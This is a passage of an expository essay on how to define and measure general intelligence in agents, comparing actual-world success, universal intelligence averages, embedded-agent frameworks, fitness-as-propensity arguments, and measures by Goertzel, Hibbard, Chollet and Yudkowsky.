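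Suppose one program forecasts a shop's sales by learning from past data, and another always repeats last year's figure. If a flood closes the road to the shop, the learning program's forecast may be wrong while last year's figure happens to be right. The second program is then more successful, even though only the first has adapted. A fixed program that never loses at tic-tac-toe succeeds completely at its task, but it is not intelligent by Wang's definition because it never learns.

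Wang and supporters of the actual-world definition agree that limited resources matter. Hibbard found Wang's argument on this point convincing. He combined it with an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information to argue for measuring intelligence with finite machines.

### Reasons to judge agents by the actual world

One attraction of the actual-world definition is that nobody has to decide how much imaginary worlds matter. People are still uncertain about the actual world, so they need beliefs about it to predict an agent's score, but those beliefs affect only the estimate. If two people predict different scores because they disagree about the world, at most one of them is right, and further evidence can help show which. With universal intelligence, two people who use different reference machines can both calculate their scores correctly and still disagree about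 which agent is more intelligent.

Under this definition, intelligence also depends on what an agent does to the actual world. Someone who wants to know whether a program will discover a drug or replace an accountant cares about its results in that world. Its performance in thousands of randomly generated environments is useful to them only as evidence of those results.

An agent's initial knowledge also counts. Hibbard (2014) remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving car would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge of roads, so it would have to learn about steering and collisions while driving. Google's engineers supplied their car with maps and speed limits and programmed it to let a cyclist pass before turning right.

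This is a good reason to prefer Google's car as a driver, but it doesn't settle which system is more intelligent. Most people would also rather ride with an experienced bus driver than with a brilliant student who has never driven. AIXI also does worse partly because it is put on the road too soon. Hibbard suggests that an advanced agent should first watch safer agents act, and take control only when it has an accurate model of the world. If anyone could run AIXI, it might drive very well after watching enough traffic. Legg and Hutter can accept this and say that the car has more knowledge while AIXI is better at acquiring it.

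Time spent computing matters in the actual world too. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment doesn't change until the agent chooses an action, however long that takes. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres while its computer thinks for three seconds, so an excellent decision can come too late. Russell's bounded optimality therefore gives a program a fixed amount of time at each step, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the agent takes a default action and the program continues computing during the next step. However, the measure as Orseau and Ring present it is still an average over a set of environments, weighted by the probability of each.

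Fatal mistakes are harder to represent. A universal-intelligence environment can stop rewarding an agent after a serious error, but the agent keeps computing as before. Bounded optimality also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so nothing in the environment can destroy it. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its computer or memory.

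### When the environment runs the agent

Orseau and Ring's *space-time embedded intelligence* removes this separation in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment. The agent can propose changes to its own code, but the environment determines what the code becomes and might damage or erase it. At this stage, an imaginary outside computer with unlimited speed still runs the agent. They then remove that computer, and the environment does the agent's computing. A real program is in this position because it runs on a chip that needs power and can overheat.

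No separate actions and observations remain, only the agent's changing contents. Let π₁ be the program that its designers write, and let πₜ be everything in the agent's part of the environment at step t, including its code and memory. The value of a history is then:

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum runs over everything the agent could become at the next step. The environment, ρ, gives the probability of each possibility. The utility, u, is a number from 0 to 1 for how good the history is so far, γₜ is the weight of step t, and the weights add up to 1. The last term is the value of everything that happens afterwards. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among programs no longer than a chosen limit. Without a limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring suggest setting the limit to the number of bits that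 programmers are willing to write.

One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A pattern of cells is the agent's "heart", which small moving patterns called gliders can destroy. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 after that. Suppose a tough program has a 90% chance of surviving each step. Another program has only an 80% chance of surviving the first step, but if it survives that step, it learns to avoid gliders and survives forever.

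| Weights of successive steps | Value of the tough program | Value of the learning program |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, and so on | 0.47 | 0.80 |

The tough program is slightly better if the first few steps matter most, but much worse if later steps get more weight. Putting the agent inside the environment accounts for death and computing time, but someone still has to choose the utility function and the time weights.

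The formula also doesn't fully avoid averaging over environments. If ρ described our universe exactly, V would be expected success in the actual world. Orseau and Ring allow this interpretation but call it arguably unrealistic, because nobody is certain what the true environment is. They recommend treating ρ as a mixture that gives some weight to every computable environment and favours those that fit what people know about the world, which again requires a prior. They admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and Hibbard adds in his book that the framework provides no way to calculate it. The framework makes so few assumptions that it can describe almost any relationship between an agent and its surroundings, so it doesn't help anyone find out what those surroundings are like.

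An agent inside its environment may also have to reason about itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who consider the embedded framework a better fit for the real world than the usual one. But in one model based on formal logic, they found that an agent that reasons in a simple way about its future versions can put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring's definition avoids this problem because it ranks initial programs by their results, whether or not those programs reason about themselves. However, it doesn't help anyone write the best program.

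### Success depends on who else is present

An environment that contains an agent's code can treat that agent differently from others that behave in the same way. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, there is an environment that never rewards it and always rewards every other agent. Other agents can also affect an agent's success by competing with it, without singling it out.

Wakeling and Bak studied intelligence as success in an agent's environment using simple neural networks called minibrains. In each round, 251 agents independently joined one of two groups, and those in the smaller group won. An agent with a memory of three chose based on which group had won each of the last three rounds. After each round, an agent's network weakened the connections that had produced its choice if the agent had lost, and left them unchanged if it had won.

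All the agents in these trials had 48 neurons in their middle layer:

| Agent | Other agents | How often the agent won |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of 3 | 250 agents with a memory of 2 | About 99.8% |
| Memory of 8 | 250 agents with a memory of 4 | No better than tossing a coin |
| Any memory from 1 to 8 | An even mixture of memories from 1 to 8 | Less than 50% |

An agent with a memory of three was almost unbeatable in one population and worse than random guessing in another, because agents with the same memory tend to crowd into the same group. Suppose a quarter of them won the last time they saw a pattern of results. When the pattern comes up again, those winners repeat their choice. The other three quarters choose at random, so half of them join the winners' old group. That group now has 62.5% of the agents and loses. If x is the share that won last time, the share that wins this time is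 (1 − x)/2. With repetition, this share approaches one third.

A single agent with a slightly longer memory can learn to predict the crowd and join the other group. But if all 251 agents had a memory of three, each would eventually win only about a third of the time on average. Under the actual-world definition, copying a very intelligent agent 250 times would make the original much less intelligent, even though nothing inside it changed.

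Wakeling and Bak accept this consequence and say that success and intelligence "cannot be separated". Their experiments show that success depends on the other agents, but it doesn't follow that intelligence does. The agent with a memory of eight failed because of its own design. It could see 256 patterns of results, far too many for its 48 middle neurons to handle. In other trials, agents with a memory of five did better against a population with a memory of four when the agents had more middle neurons. Someone could use facts like these to compare agents across many populations, which would be a small version of the averaging definition.

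The coin is also a problem for anyone who equates intelligence with success, because an agent that chose at random would beat every minibrain in the mixed population. Wakeling and Bak suggest that a truly intelligent system should also let success and failure affect its decisions. This requirement would exclude the coin, but it concerns how an agent works, and the definition was supposed to depend only on results.

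Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that Legg and Hutter's definition treats the environment as fixed in advance and therefore excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. That seems too strong, since a chess environment can include a program that plays the other side and responds to every move. But Weinbaum and Veitas are also concerned with agents whose goals develop as they interact, and a framework that fixes rewards at the start doesn't explain where those goals come from.

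### Whether generality still matters

General ability can be useful even if only one environment counts, because flexibility helps when conditions there change, as the example of Kasparov showed. Sternberg observes that a kind of work may be valuable at one time and worth little at another, and that some political leaders succeed under one set of conditions but fail when the economy collapses. IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century in every country that researchers studied. The rise was too fast for genetic change to explain, and Sternberg attributes it to people adapting to a world with more technology and schooling.

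Whether generality makes an agent more successful depends on how much the world changes. The specialist from the first section scores 0.95 in A and 0.20 elsewhere, while the learner scores 0.70 everywhere. Suppose the actual world resembles A for the first 60% of the period and B for the rest. The specialist's overall score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65, so the learner is more successful. As before, the specialist does better only if A's share is more than two thirds. But here the weights are the shares of time the world actually spends in each condition, so nobody has to choose them.

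The learner's advantage isn't guaranteed, because learning takes time and data, and a changing world may not provide enough of either. The success of take-the-best on real data suggests that a flexible method can perform worse than a simple one when data is scarce. The value of generality in the actual world therefore depends on how often conditions change and how quickly an agent can adjust.

Which agent is more intelligent also depends on whether success means the actual result or the expected one. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the world would resemble B for the whole period, but it turned out to resemble A. The specialist's actual success was 0.95, and the learner's was 0.70. But the specialist's expected success was only 0.65, so the learner was more intelligent by that measure, even though it never needed its ability to cope with B. Expected success counts abilities an agent might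 have needed, in proportion to how likely it was to need them.

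## Luck, wealth and survival as objections to actual-world success

A lottery winner, an heir and a bacterium can all succeed in the actual world without being intelligent. These cases are awkward for a definition of intelligence as actual-world success, especially a strict version that counts only what an agent actually achieved. Each case has a reasonable reply, but the replies bring back much of what the definition was supposed to avoid.

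### The game of twenty banknotes

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and, for each note in turn, asks the player "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by saying yes, and the questioner keeps it if the player says no. After trying both answers a few times, a sensible player settles on "Yes". But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A player who isn't intelligent enough to notice how the game works might say no in that round and survive.

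If intelligence is the result an agent actually gets, the dim player was the more intelligent one in round 13. Legg and Hutter call this kind of success "dumb luck". They think an intelligent agent can fail in a particular situation, as long as it takes the actions we would expect to be most likely to succeed.

Whether "Yes" is the right bet depends on how likely the gun is. Suppose the player values staying alive at $10 million and "No" is safe. Saying yes gains $10 if there is no gun and loses $10 million if there is, so the two balance when the chance of a gun is about one in a million. If the chance is one in ten million, the average loss from the gun is $1, and saying yes is still worth $9 more than saying no. If it is one in 100,000, the average loss is $100, and the player should say no.

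Twelve safe rounds alone can't make the risk that small. If a player knew only that saying yes had been safe twelve times, Laplace's rule of succession would give a 1/14 chance of a different result in the next round. It would take about a million safe rounds to bring that down to one in a million. A player who says yes without worrying is relying on general knowledge about people, who rarely shoot strangers during party games. The player might also reason that a questioner who shoots people for saying no is just as likely, so the two dangers cancel, leaving only the $10 to consider.

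The natural reply to the luck objection is to score agents by expected success, but the score then depends on how much the description of the environment leaves unspecified, as with the shuffled pack of cards. If the environment is this particular questioner, always saying yes has low expected success too. To give the sensible player credit, the scorer has to average over other questioners the player might have met, nearly all of them harmless. The average also has to reflect what the player could have known, because the same answer is foolish if the player has glimpsed the gun and sensible otherwise.

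Alternatively, a defender could judge agents only after enough trials for luck to even out. In the game with two fair coins, someone who always guesses two heads does better than someone who always guesses one head on a quarter of the tosses. After 100 tosses, the worse guesser would be ahead well under 1% of the time. A long record of small bets is therefore good evidence of skill, and the strict definition ranks agents sensibly when they have such a record. It does worse when success depends on rare, large events, because a person can die only once and one lottery win can be worth more than a lifetime of wages.

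### A billion dollars

A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone achieve most of their goals, in nearly any job or country, at any time in the past century. Under the strict actual-world definition, inheriting money therefore makes people more intelligent, provided they spend it on getting what they want, but nobody thinks that it does.

Legg and Hutter's informal definition seems at first to have the same problem, because the past century contains a wide range of environments. A billion dollars is useful in far more of them than knowing when each US president was born, yet people are more willing to count such knowledge as part of intelligence.

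Their formula deals with this better than their wording does. A bank balance is part of the state of the environment, and every agent enters a given environment in the same starting state. An agent can't take its fortune from one environment to the next, so it contributes only its policy. The formula also excludes physical strength, because the body is part of the environment and the agent only sends it instructions. Charm counts in part, because knowing what to say to people is part of the policy but having a pleasant face isn't.

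This distinction is clear for a program but less clear for a person, whose strength, charm and memory all depend on the same body. Money can also buy ability, for example through a good education, so anyone who wants to exclude wealth from a person's intelligence has to decide from what age to exclude it.

A defender of the actual-world definition can borrow the idea of an equal start. Suppose Ann and Ben each want to build a successful company, but only Ann inherited a fortune. The table gives each person's chance of success with and without an inherited fortune.

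| | Starting poor | Starting rich |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.95 |

From where they actually started, Ann's chance is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.20, mostly because of the money. If both had started poor, Ann would still have had the better chance, perhaps because she manages well with very little, but if both had started rich, Ben would have. Giving them equal starts therefore doesn't settle who is more intelligent until someone chooses which start they share.

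The scorer could use both starts and weight them by how common they are. If one person in ten starts rich, Ann averages 0.35 and Ben 0.275. If half do, Ann averages 0.55 and Ben 0.575. They tie when 40% start rich. The scorer can find these weights by counting how many entrepreneurs have rich parents, but Ann and Ben's ranking then depends on how rich other people's parents are.

Another possibility is to compare each person with others who started in the same position. Ann would get credit only for doing better than other heirs. This removes most of the advantage of wealth, but it makes her score depend on how able the other heirs are. It also provides no way to compare the best heir with the best person who started with nothing.

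### Bacteria and horseshoe crabs

Legg and Hutter raise the survival problem while discussing how to test animals. Psychologists can check an IQ test for children by seeing whether it predicts later school performance, but it is less clear what a test for animals should predict. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

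Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, supports the remark with examples of organisms that have lasted far longer than humans without anything like general intelligence. Cyanobacteria have existed for about three billion years. Horseshoe crabs have changed little in 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Intelligence also doesn't seem to have helped much in disasters. When an asteroid wiped out about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and lived in burrows or water. Klotz adds that humans seem to be the only species to have invented ways of destroying itself.

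Klotz questions the value of general intelligence and doesn't define intelligence as survival. But anyone who did would have to rank cyanobacteria above people.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because it sets a single species against whole groups of related species. Humans are mammals, and mammals survived the asteroid too. Every living thing has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the beginning of life, so no surviving line is older than any other. Horseshoe crabs have just stayed the same for longer. Klotz also picks out simple organisms that lasted, though a great many others died out. These points weaken the claim that intelligence is bad for survival, but they don't help someone who equates intelligence with survival, because bacteria are still extremely good at surviving.

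A better reply is that the bacteria example refutes only one choice of goal. The actual-world definition requires a goal, but that goal doesn't have to be survival. If the goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, bacteria score nothing. Legg and Hutter's remark applies only if success is measured by survival or offspring.

This reply requires someone to choose the goal. Klotz objects that people tend to choose things that people are good at, such as technology and culture, and then find that people are the most successful species. Klotz tries to avoid this by using persistence as a neutral standard, but acknowledges others, including total mass, by which plants come first and bacteria second. Persistence may not be neutral either, because it favours organisms that live in stable places and can do without large brains.

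Judging each agent by its own goals, as Sternberg does with people, rewards having easy goals. A thermostat whose only goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees succeeds nearly all the time, while most scientists fail at most of what they attempt. To rank the scientist above the thermostat, the scorer has to give both the same variety of goals and decide how much each goal matters, which amounts to averaging performance over tasks.

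If survival is the goal, we still have to decide whose survival counts. Klotz cites one study in which bird species with relatively large brains had lower death rates, and another in which mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. A large brain may therefore help an individual live longer while making its species more likely to die out. Whether it counts as an advantage may depend on whether the agent is the individual or the species.

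The results also depend on when success is measured. Klotz notes that great size helped dinosaurs find food and fight off predators, until the asteroid made it a liability. Large dinosaurs were doing very well in the actual world just before the impact. Whether they were well adapted overall depends on how much weight an asteroid strike gets, and one history of the Earth provides little evidence about what that weight should be.

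### Success by definition

People often explain success by intelligence. If intelligence just means success, "she succeeded because she was intelligent" means only that she succeeded because she succeeded. Psychologists learned something when they found that IQ scores predict school grades, because they measured the two separately. If they had defined intelligence as getting good grades, the link between intelligence and grades would have been true by definition.

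Intelligence also seems to be a disadvantage sometimes, which the definition makes impossible. A negotiator who is plainly incapable of scheming may be easier to trust and so get better deals. In Wakeling and Bak's experiments, an agent with a longer memory sometimes did worse than a coin flip. Someone who equates intelligence with success has to say that the longer memory made the agent less intelligent, and so can't describe the result as a case where intelligence was a disadvantage.

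The averaging definition has a version of this problem. Legg and Hutter say that an agent with high universal intelligence (Υ) must, by definition, work well in a wide range of environments, so its high average performance across them is not a discovery. Adding memory to an agent can't raise its intelligence while lowering that average, because the definition equates the two.

The averaging definition leaves open whether an agent with a high average does well in the actual world, since the actual world is only one of the environments in the average and usually has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter can therefore explain an agent's success in the actual world by its general ability, and they could turn out to be wrong. They lose this advantage if they choose a prior like Hibbard's that puts almost all of the weight on the actual world, because the average is then nearly the same as the success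 it is meant to explain.

### The same problem with fitness

Biologists have argued about a similar circularity for more than a century. In 1864 Herbert Spencer summarised natural selection as the survival of the fittest. In 1968 the biologist C. H. Waddington described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry). If this means the ones that leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition. Opponents of natural selection said that the theory therefore explained nothing.

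The philosophers Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) answered that fitness is a *propensity*, a tendency to survive and reproduce that an organism has whether or not it actually does so. They measured it by the expected number of offspring. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a forthcoming paper on the debate, gives the example of a wildebeest that has a 30% chance of having no offspring, a 20% chance of one, a 30% chance of two and a 20% chance of three. Its fitness is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, even if a lion eats it before it has any offspring.

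The standard illustration, which Michael Scriven introduced in 1959, involves identical twins living in the same place. In one version, lightning kills one twin and the other goes on to have children. The twins seem equally fit despite their different luck. Similarly, two sensible players of the banknote game would be equally intelligent even if only one of them met the questioner with the gun.

A propensity can explain a result without being identical to it. A fragile glass may never break, but if it does, its fragility is part of the reason. In the same way, if intelligence is a propensity to succeed, an intelligent agent can fail, and its intelligence can help explain its successes. The explanation is not very informative until someone says what the propensity depends on, as a physicist could for the glass.

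Critics found several problems with this answer, and most of them also apply to expected success. Sober (2019) points out in *Fitness and the Twins* that the fitness of a single organism is almost always unknowable, because it lives only once. Estimating it from one life is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. Evolutionary theory doesn't need these estimates because it is about traits, such as running fast, that many organisms share. Tossing 1,000 different coins once each gives a good estimate of their average bias but almost no information about any particular coin.

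People who want to measure intelligence usually want to know how intelligent a particular individual is, and they can't learn this just from knowing that people with some trait tend to succeed. Sober notes that one could in principle clone an organism many times and raise the clones in identical environments, though this would also require cloning all the other organisms it interacts with. Programs are much easier to copy, so the objection is less serious for them, provided the tester can restart their surroundings too.

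Sober also doubts that the twins have to be equally fit. If one stood at the top of a mountain and the other at the bottom, the lightning was more likely to strike the first. Even if they stood side by side, their positions differed slightly. Sober thinks there is no single correct answer to whether they shared an environment. The same is true of the players in the banknote game. They played the same game but faced different questioners, so whether they shared an environment depends on how finely one describes it.

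It is also hard to tell propensity from luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which biologists estimate the fitnesses of two populations to be in the ratio 7 to 3, but the next generation splits 5 to 5. The split may be due to chance or to a wrong estimate. If the estimate came only from counting earlier generations, those counts might also have reflected luck, and the same problem applies to counts from further back. The entry proposes studying how the organisms' traits help them cope with their environment, independently of how many offspring they had. For intelligence, that would mean looking at how an agent makes its decisions. This is probably good advice, but it departs from both definitions, which judge agents by results alone.

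### Expected success can mislead

Even when everyone knows the probabilities, the expected result isn't always the right thing to measure. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) describes a population of 10 that each year has an even chance of tripling or dying out. Its expected size grows by 50% a year, but it will almost certainly go extinct. After three years, it has a 1/8 chance of having 270 members and a 7/8 chance of having none, so its expected size is 33.75.

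An investor who repeatedly stakes everything on the same favorable odds has the highest expected wealth but almost certainly ends up with nothing. If reward is money, this investor has higher expected success than one who keeps some money back. A defender of the actual-world definition could define reward so that ruin counts for more, but then the ranking depends on how much worse ruin is than a poor result.

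The problem can arise without extinction. Suppose every member of type A always has two offspring, while in each generation the members of type B either all have one or all have three, with equal probability. Both types average two offspring. But if each type starts with one individual and B alternates between one and three, after ten generations there are 1,024 of A and 243 of B. Examples like this persuaded many philosophers that variation lowers fitness. In 1989 Beatty and Mills, then publishing as Susan Finsen, criticised the definition they had proposed ten years earlier.

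*Much Ado About ‘N’othing* defends the propensity view by arguing that this comparison is unfair. When populations multiply, the relevant average is the geometric mean, which comes from multiplying the numbers and taking a root. The geometric mean of 1 and 3 is only about 1.73. A fair rival to a type that always has two offspring would have one or four, whose geometric mean is 2. Alternating between one and four also gives 1,024 after ten generations. On this account, variation does no harm in itself. This seems a good defence of propensities, but it gives up the simple rule that fitness is always the ordinary average number of offspring, because the right average depends on whether gains add up or multiply.

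Comparisons of fitness also depend on how much time is allowed. A mother with five sons and five daughters has as many offspring as one with ten daughters, so any difference in their fitness shows up only among their grandchildren. Sober sees no limit in principle to how many generations may matter. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey have proposed a definition that averages over every possible line of descendants as the number of generations grows without limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition handles the known counterexamples, but it needs several assumptions, including that population sizes don't change chaotically. Frédéric Bouchard instead measures fitness by a lineage's chance of persisting for a given length of time, which someone has to choose.

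Expected success is a better definition than actual success, but it requires assigning weights to cases that mostly didn't happen. To discount luck, a scorer has to consider how the agent would have done with other questioners. To discount wealth, the scorer has to consider other starting points, and to keep bacteria from ranking first, other goals and conditions. The weights can often come from how common such cases are in the actual world. A defender of actual success who rejects all weights has to accept that the player who said no in round 13 was the intelligent one.

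## Measures weighted towards the world we live in

Anyone who scores an agent by averaging over other questioners, starting points and goals has to decide how much each one counts. Several researchers have kept the averaging definition but tried to base the weights on the actual world, so that an agent's score depends mostly on the environments and goals that people and practical machines face.

### Separate weights for environments and goals

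In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) wanted to capture the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which combines "an element of universality" with some specialisation. His *pragmatic general intelligence* is the generalised sum from the first section, which weights each environment μ by ν(μ) and each goal g within that environment by γ(g, μ). A goal such as finding water can therefore count for more in a desert than in a rainforest.

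The weights in the formula don't have to depend on program length. Universal intelligence gives chess almost no weight, but someone who thinks chess makes up 1% of what matters can give it a weight of 0.01.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that two agents that act identically have the same universal intelligence, even if one needs infinitely more computation. The same is true of pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel's *efficient* version therefore divides by the resources used:

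Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T) · η(Q) / Q

The first four factors come from the original sum. V is the agent's expected reward over an interval T, and τ excludes intervals of the wrong length for judging the goal. Q is the time, memory and energy the agent uses on the goal, combined into one number. η(Q) is the probability that it uses that amount, and the sum now also runs over every possible Q.

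Dividing achievement by the computing used can favour agents that hardly try. An agent that gives up after one unit of computing and earns 0.01 by luck scores 0.01, while an agent that uses 1,000 units to earn 0.9 scores 0.0009. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* mentions the alternative of treating achievement and resource use as separate objectives. One agent then beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so many pairs of agents cannot be ranked.

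Goertzel also defines *intellectual breadth*, which measures how evenly an agent's performance is spread over different contexts. If eight contexts have equal weight and an agent does equally well in all of them, its breadth is 3 bits. If it succeeds in only one, its breadth is 0. An agent that is equally bad at all eight also has 3 bits, so breadth can distinguish a generalist from a specialist like Deep Blue but doesn't measure how well the generalist performs.

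### Environments that behave like physics

Hibbard starts from a finite set of environments. In his first model, each environment is a machine with n internal states, where n lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit H:

intelligence of π = Σ (W(n) / N(n)) · V(π, f)

The sum runs over all the machines f. W(n) is the total weight of the machines with n states, and N(n) is the number of those machines. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 4,096 machines with two states and about three million with three. A tester can still give the two groups equal total weight, or give more to the group with three states. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score, and the upper limit means the weights don't have to shrink towards zero as environments get more complex. V also has a time limit that depends on n, so agents can have longer to learn in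 larger environments.

However, machines of the same size have equal weight, which is why all agents tie in Hibbard's no-free-lunch theorem. His revised model replaces the machines with programs in an ordinary programming language. The programs have a fixed amount of memory and a minimum and maximum length. Actions and observations are numbers.

Short programs that mix arithmetic with conditions tend to produce outputs that change smoothly with their inputs, apart from occasional jumps. For example, a program might set a room's temperature to 15 degrees plus twice the heater setting, and sound an alarm above 30 degrees. An agent that has seen setting 2 give 19 degrees and setting 4 give 23 can guess that setting 3 will give 21. If the program paired settings with temperatures arbitrarily, the agent could not use the first two results to predict the third.

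Hibbard supports these weights by arguing that numerical variables describe most of the physical world and that people predict it best with numerical programs. This is a good reason to expect smoothness, but many worlds unlike ours are also smooth. A short program chosen at random is unlikely to contain anything like a cyclist, a language or a customer, so skill at driving or negotiating would count for little. *AI Evaluation* (2014) warns that in most environments from a universal distribution, all agents score the same, or soon die or get stuck. Random numerical programs could have the same problem. Hibbard calls the model a good candidate and leaves the language, the limits and the weights open.

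### Charging for prior knowledge and practice

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system arbitrarily skilled at a known task by building in enough knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. By this definition, if engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training program is the intelligent system and the finished network is only its product.

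His formula gives the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)]

The solution of a task, in the table below, is the shortest program that reaches the required skill.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The level of skill the task requires |
| ω | The value the tester places on reaching that level |
| C | A course of training that brings the system to that level; the sum runs over all such courses |
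| p(C) | The probability of that course |
| P | Priors: the share of the solution already present in the system before training |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information received in training, as a share of the solution |
| G | Generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution still missing, given the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training examples |

Chollet illustrates G with points on a line. In training, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest programs consistent with both examples answers "true" only for numbers above zero. This program fails the test, where the right answer for −0.1 is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of whichever is nearer to the new number succeeds. G is high when the shortest program that fits the training examples needs a lot of rewriting to pass the test.

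Chollet's formula conflicts with Legg and Hutter's view of Occam's razor. They want to reward someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. In the formula, G is 0 whenever the simplest rule that fits the examples also works in the test, so such a task adds nothing to the score. Chollet grants that this may seem counter-intuitive, and replies that such a task involves no real novelty. But finding the simplest rule can be very hard, as it often is in physics, and the formula gives no credit for finding it.

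It is also unclear which built-in features should count as priors. Chollet wants innate knowledge of the world to lower a system's score, but not innate ways of learning, which he considers part of intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is subjective, since a brain mechanism for navigating in two dimensions could fall on either side. The formula doesn't make this distinction, because P includes anything in the starting system that helps to describe the solution. The formula also depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly.

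*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as questions and answers, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems fair, and Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only true one.

### Steering the future cheaply

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some preference order, as Deep Blue steered chess games towards wins. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from Deep Blue, and from bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes human engineering from natural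 selection, which also works across many domains but is slower and needs far more computation.

His blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* measures optimisation by how rare such good outcomes are. This can be written as:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(1/s)

Here s is the share of possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved. An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 represents 10 bits.

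A commenter called Toby objected that rare outcomes can be easy to reach. Only two strings of 10 million bits never have the same bit twice in a row, so producing one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, although a few lines of code can do it. Many more strings would play as a pleasant song, so composing one takes fewer bits of optimisation but is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy only because people see the pattern immediately. It would be the harder target for a system guessing blindly. Another commenter noted that real outcomes aren't discrete and can't just be counted, so someone has to choose how to measure s.

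Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining optimisation power, range and efficiency. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises his original proposal, from October 2008, as dividing optimisation power by either the resources needed or the earlier optimisation that went into the system. The economist Robin Hanson replied that dividing by resources "makes little sense" and suggested describing a system's output as a function of its inputs. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another 80 bits with two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the minds may not be equally well designed. He thought he might have to settle for saying that one mind is better than another when it does more with the same resources, which leaves some pairs unranked.

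### Stored answers and learning

To see how the measures differ, suppose the solution to a kind of puzzle takes 1,000 bits to describe. One system, the memoriser, has the solution built in. Another, the learner, starts with 200 bits of the solution and works out the rest from a few detailed examples. After training, both solve 90% of new puzzles.

| Measure | On this puzzle alone | With nine other kinds of puzzle |
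|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic general intelligence | Equal | Learner higher |
| Efficient pragmatic general intelligence | Memoriser higher | Memoriser may still be higher |
| Hibbard's revised measure | Equal | Learner higher |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learner higher | Learner higher |
| Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Depends which costs count | Learner has the wider range, but costs still matter |

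The second column assumes that all ten kinds of puzzle have equal weight, that the memoriser fails the nine it has no answers for, and that the learner solves 90% of each kind. Pragmatic general intelligence is then 0.09 for the memoriser and 0.9 for the learner. But if looking up an answer takes one unit of resources and working one out takes 100, the efficient version, which accounts for computation, reverses the ranking, giving the memoriser 0.09 and the learner 0.009.

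The learner scores higher than the memoriser on Chollet's measure, even on a single puzzle. If the memoriser needs 10 bits to find the right stored solution, its priors (P) are 0.99, its experience (E) is 0.01 and its generalisation difficulty (G) is at most 0.01, so its score, G / (P + E), is at most 0.01. The learner's priors are 0.2 and its experience is 0.8. If the simplest program that fits its examples lacks 500 of the solution's 1,000 bits, its generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Its score is then also 0.5, at least 50 times the memoriser's.

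Priors and experience add up to 1 for both systems because a system that ends up with all of this solution must have got it from its starting state or its training, unless it made a lucky guess. The learner therefore scores higher entirely because of G. The denominator matters more when comparing two learners. If a slower one forgets what it has seen and has to receive the same information again, its experience might rise to 1.8, which would halve its ratio to 0.25.

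Yudkowsky's definition can give either answer, depending on whether the scorer counts the work that went into building each system. Both systems hit an equally small target, and the memoriser does it with less computation. But if the building work counts, the memoriser's total includes whatever work it took to find the solution.

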